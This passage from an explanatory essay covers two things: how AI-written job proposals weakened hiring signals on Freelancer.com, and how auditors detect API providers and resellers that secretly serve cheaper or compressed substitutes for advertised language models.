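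Before ChatGPT, the average application took only a minute and a half, but even this small effort was informative. Workers who spent more time wrote better-fitting proposals, and the same was true when Galdin and Silbert compared different applications by the same worker. Among the workers who got hired, those who had spent more time were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The signal weakened after language models became common:

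| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that improves the chance of hiring as much as one standard deviation of score | 26 dollars | 15 dollars |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for 3 more points of score | +5 percentage points | about 0 |

Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals from this tool scored 11.9 on average, and workers who spent longer on them tended to get lower scores. Scores became more spread out, but a good score no longer predicted which workers would do the job well. In this respect the market moved towards pooling.

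Workers used the platform's tool for only 14% of the later applications, though many probably used ChatGPT or something similar, which isn't recorded in the data. Employers couldn't see who had used a tool, so workers who still wrote their own proposals lost much of the benefit of writing a good one.

This comparison is between two periods, and other things changed between them, including the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63. But the timing supports Galdin and Silbert's explanation. Employers' response to the score began to fall shortly after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the platform introduced its tool. The average score for the same workers also jumped when the tool arrived. Employers still treated a better proposal as worth 15 dollars in 2024, so the signal retained some value.

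### What the hiring model simulates

The observations don't show whether less able workers got more of the jobs, because nobody observes ability directly. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT. Workers differ in ability and in their cost of doing the job. Making an effort produces a noisy signal and, as in Spence's model, is easier for abler workers. Employers form a belief about ability from the signal, the price and the worker's visible record, then hire the applicant who offers the best expected value, or nobody.

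In the fitted model, the correlation between signal and ability was 0.55. Visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers had little else to go on. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without written signals:

- Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.
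- Average wages fell by 5%.
- Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, and employers' gains rose by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker hires.

Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs. Without a signal, they have to compete on price against workers who can afford to charge less.

The 19% and 14% are simulation results, not measurements of who got hired after 2022. The actual change may be smaller, because the simulation removes the signal completely, while the signal's observed value to employers fell by about two fifths. The model also leaves out the effects of AI on coding itself. It infers ability from workers' effort and prices, so the results depend on its assumption that more able workers find effort easier.

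Other studies agree that letters have become less informative. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also used data from Freelancer, concluded that AI-assisted writing weakened cover letters as a hiring signal, and that the loss could be greater in labour markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The better letters didn't bring more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standardised parts that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Applicants who could prove they wrote their own letters might therefore still benefit from them.

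### Telling language models apart

The hidden type can also be the language model that wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. It was right about half the time from the first token alone, and its accuracy levelled off at around 256 tokens. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced accuracy, which means that much of the evidence lay in the choice of words rather than their order.

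Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. With four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Nobody in this experiment gained from recognition or imitation, and none of the models was trying to sound like another. The results therefore show how much the sources differ before any source starts imitating another.

### When the provider gains by hiding

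A company that sells access to a language model does have a stake in the verdict. A provider that runs the advertised model is the target sender, and one that secretly runs a cheaper model is the mimic. The customer sees only the answers. Perfect imitation would mean running the advertised model, which would eliminate the saving, so a dishonest provider looks for a cheaper substitute that writes almost the same way. One such substitute is a compressed version of the advertised model, which stores the model's parameters with less precision.

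Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested a classifier like Sun and colleagues' on compressed models and found that it did no better than guessing. The table compares their results with those for pairs of models in the earlier study.

| Pair to tell apart | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat models from different companies | 97% to 99.9% | Sun and colleagues |
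| Two sizes of Qwen2.5 | 63% to 86% | Sun and colleagues |
| A model and its compressed version | 49% to 52% | Cai and colleagues |

Many answers together can reveal differences that single answers don't. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that compares whole collections of answers:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.
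2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. If answers from the same source agree with each other more than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ.
4. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and repeats the calculation.

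In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The output of eleven services differed from that of the models Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

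A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty, because the provider may have compressed the model, added a watermark or made a software error. But some services differed from Meta's version by as much as an entirely different model would.

Cai and colleagues are less optimistic about the test, which detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It also loses power when a provider uses the substitute for only some requests. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version of a larger model, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would an honest one. By the earlier sample-size formula, guaranteeing detection takes 25 times as many samples when a provider replaces only a fifth of the answers as when it replaces all of them. Honest providers can also look suspicious, because different software and hardware can change a model's output slightly.

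In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at lower prices or in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models from each of three popular resellers with a fingerprinting program, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers to known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most closely matched a different model from the one advertised.

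False alarms can't explain most of these failures. On services whose true model Zhang and colleagues knew, the program wrongly failed 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 honest services would fail on average. But in two of the 11 failures, the answers matched a larger model than the one sold. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution, so at least those two failures may be errors by the program.

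A correct match doesn't guarantee the same quality either. The program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but their versions answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service, and the tests don't explain the difference.

Auditors have since widened their scope. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test, tried on 16 models, that can also estimate what share of answers came from a substitute model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) examines whether a provider delivers the amount of reasoning the customer paid for.

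Providers could also supply stronger evidence. Some report the probability that the model gave to each token, which an auditor can check against a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, though small differences between computers make it less precise and many providers don't offer the data. Watermarks don't show which model wrote a text, because a company can put the same watermark on several models.

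Secure hardware comes closest to producing a message that the mimic can't send. The processor runs the model in a protected area and issues a certificate that identifies the program and the model's parameters. In Cai and colleagues' test, running the model this way reduced a busy server's output by only about 3%. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. As with other verifiable disclosure, a missing certificate would suggest substitution only if every honest provider could easily supply one.
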